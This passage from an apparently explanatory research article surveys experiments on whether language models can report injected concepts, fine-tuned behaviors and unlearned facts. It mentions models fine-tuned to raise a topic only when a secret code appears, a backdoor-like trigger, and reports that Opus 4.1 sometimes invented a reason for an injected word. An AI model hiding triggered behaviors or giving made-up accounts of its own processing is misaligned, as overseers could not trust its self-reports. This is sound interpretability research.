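| Finished base model | 6 | – | 37.7% |

Moving the injection from layer 0 to layer 6 cut the finished model's accuracy by more than half. A test at a single layer, like most of Ferrara's, can therefore miss an ability that appears at another layer.

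A probe can succeed even when the model has no means of reporting the disturbance. A network with random weights has learned nothing about reporting its own states, yet before any training, a probe found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when Rubin and colleagues shuffled the labels.

Based on these results, some models can probably report some large, artificial disturbances, but their accuracy varies greatly with the model, layer and wording. It is unclear whether the models recognize that their own processing was changed or only react to something unusual.

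### Describing what fine-tuning added

Fine-tuning is closer to unlearning because it changes the model's weights. Lindsey recounts that in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to make risky choices. The models described themselves as risk-seeking when asked how they approached choices between lotteries. Lindsey also describes work by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained models to weigh the features of a decision according to randomly chosen numbers. The models could then report those numbers fairly accurately without seeing any of their own choices.

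Models can also learn to predict their own behavior. *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that models trained to do this predicted their own behavior better than other models trained on the same data could predict it, and that they adjusted their predictions after their behavior changed. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) likewise argues that frontier models have privileged access to how they would respond.

A model can describe its present behavior without knowing that anyone changed it. For example, "I tend to take risks" could be true of a model that has always taken risks. An unlearned model that says it doesn't know where Marta was born may also be describing its present state correctly. It would need some evidence about its past to know that someone had removed the fact.

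In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned thousands of copies of a model, each to bring up a different topic, such as basketball, only when a message contained a secret code. They then asked each copy which topic it had been trained to bring up. A second model used the reply to guess the topic, and a third graded the guess on a five-point scale.

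Without help, the copies' replies received an average grade of 1.21. Goel and colleagues then used 4,660 copies with known topics to train an adapter that makes such copies describe their training. On 100 copies with new topics, the average grade with the adapter was 4.76. The altered weights evidently contained the answer, but the models could hardly report it without the adapter.

The adapter may work because it makes up for the missing copy of the earlier model. All its training examples were altered versions of one original model, so it could learn how they differ from that original. An unlearned model has no such training unless someone provides it.

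The skill was also narrow. Goel and colleagues trained another adapter to report the headline behind a set of invented news stories. It did this well, but each adapter was essentially useless for the other's task. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) builds on the same method, using questions such as "How did your behavior change after finetuning?"

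Single facts seem harder to report than behaviors. In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the Reader, to describe changes to its weights. For each training example, they fine-tuned another copy of the model on a new fact or behavior, added the resulting weight change to the Reader, and trained it to say what the change contained. Some examples used no change or a random one, so that the Reader would learn to say when there was nothing to report. They never mentioned the fact's subject when questioning the Reader.

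When tested on new weight changes, the Reader correctly described 16% of behaviors and 2% of facts in at least one of 100 tries (Pass@100). The correct description was still about 13% more probable per token with the matching weight change than with another change of the same type. The low score for facts is discouraging for anyone who hopes a model could name the one fact it has lost, because the Reader had thousands of training examples and the copies had demonstrably learned the facts.

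None of these experiments removed knowledge. A weight change that teaches a model "Marta was born in Brno" must encode "Brno", and a reader could in principle decode it. A change that removes the fact might also encode "Brno", for example by lowering its probability, or it might only disconnect Marta's name from an answer stored elsewhere.

### From a temporary injection to a permanent change

An injection is temporary, and the model still has normal hidden states to compare it with. Lindsey suggests that a model may detect injected concepts by registering hidden states that deviate from those expected in context. Most of the conversation provides that context without interference. Even when Fornasiere and colleagues showed the model a single sentence, it processed the question about that sentence normally.

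In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model usually called the word an accident. But when Lindsey had also injected the concept "bread" into the model's hidden states before the word appeared, it more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting the concept afterwards did not have this effect. The model was evidently checking the word against its hidden states from earlier in the conversation.

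An unlearned model has no unaltered states to compare with its current ones, because the same changed weights process every word of the conversation. Training may also have changed the layers that would have detected a deviation, or made the new states the model's baseline.

The size of the disturbance matters too. Rubin and colleagues' vectors were four times as long as a typical hidden state, and Lederman and Mahowald's injections often made the replies incoherent. Developers try to avoid such effects outside the forget set.

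How far the injection results carry over to unlearned models probably depends on the unlearning method. RMU comes closest to an injection, because it disturbs hidden states mainly on forget-set text and changes only a few layers. Later layers that react to anomalies might still work, so an RMU model could have both a disturbance to notice and a baseline to compare it with. Opus 4.1 had trouble with random vectors, which is a reason for caution, although the models that Fornasiere and colleagues tested did well with random noise. Still, Gu and colleagues' RMU model rarely expressed doubt when asked about the forgotten biology.

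NPO can shift a model's hidden states on all kinds of text, which leaves the model less to compare. When NPO damages a model badly, the clearest sign is gibberish in its replies. The model could notice this only by reading those replies, and it might no longer be able to make sense of them.

A model trained to say "I don't know" often still encodes the answer it refuses to give. The model might be able to detect this conflict, but the training also affects what it says about the conflict. If asked whether anyone removed its knowledge of Marta's birthplace, such a model might answer "I don't know" because it has learned to say this whenever her name comes up. Its reply then wouldn't show whether it had detected the change.
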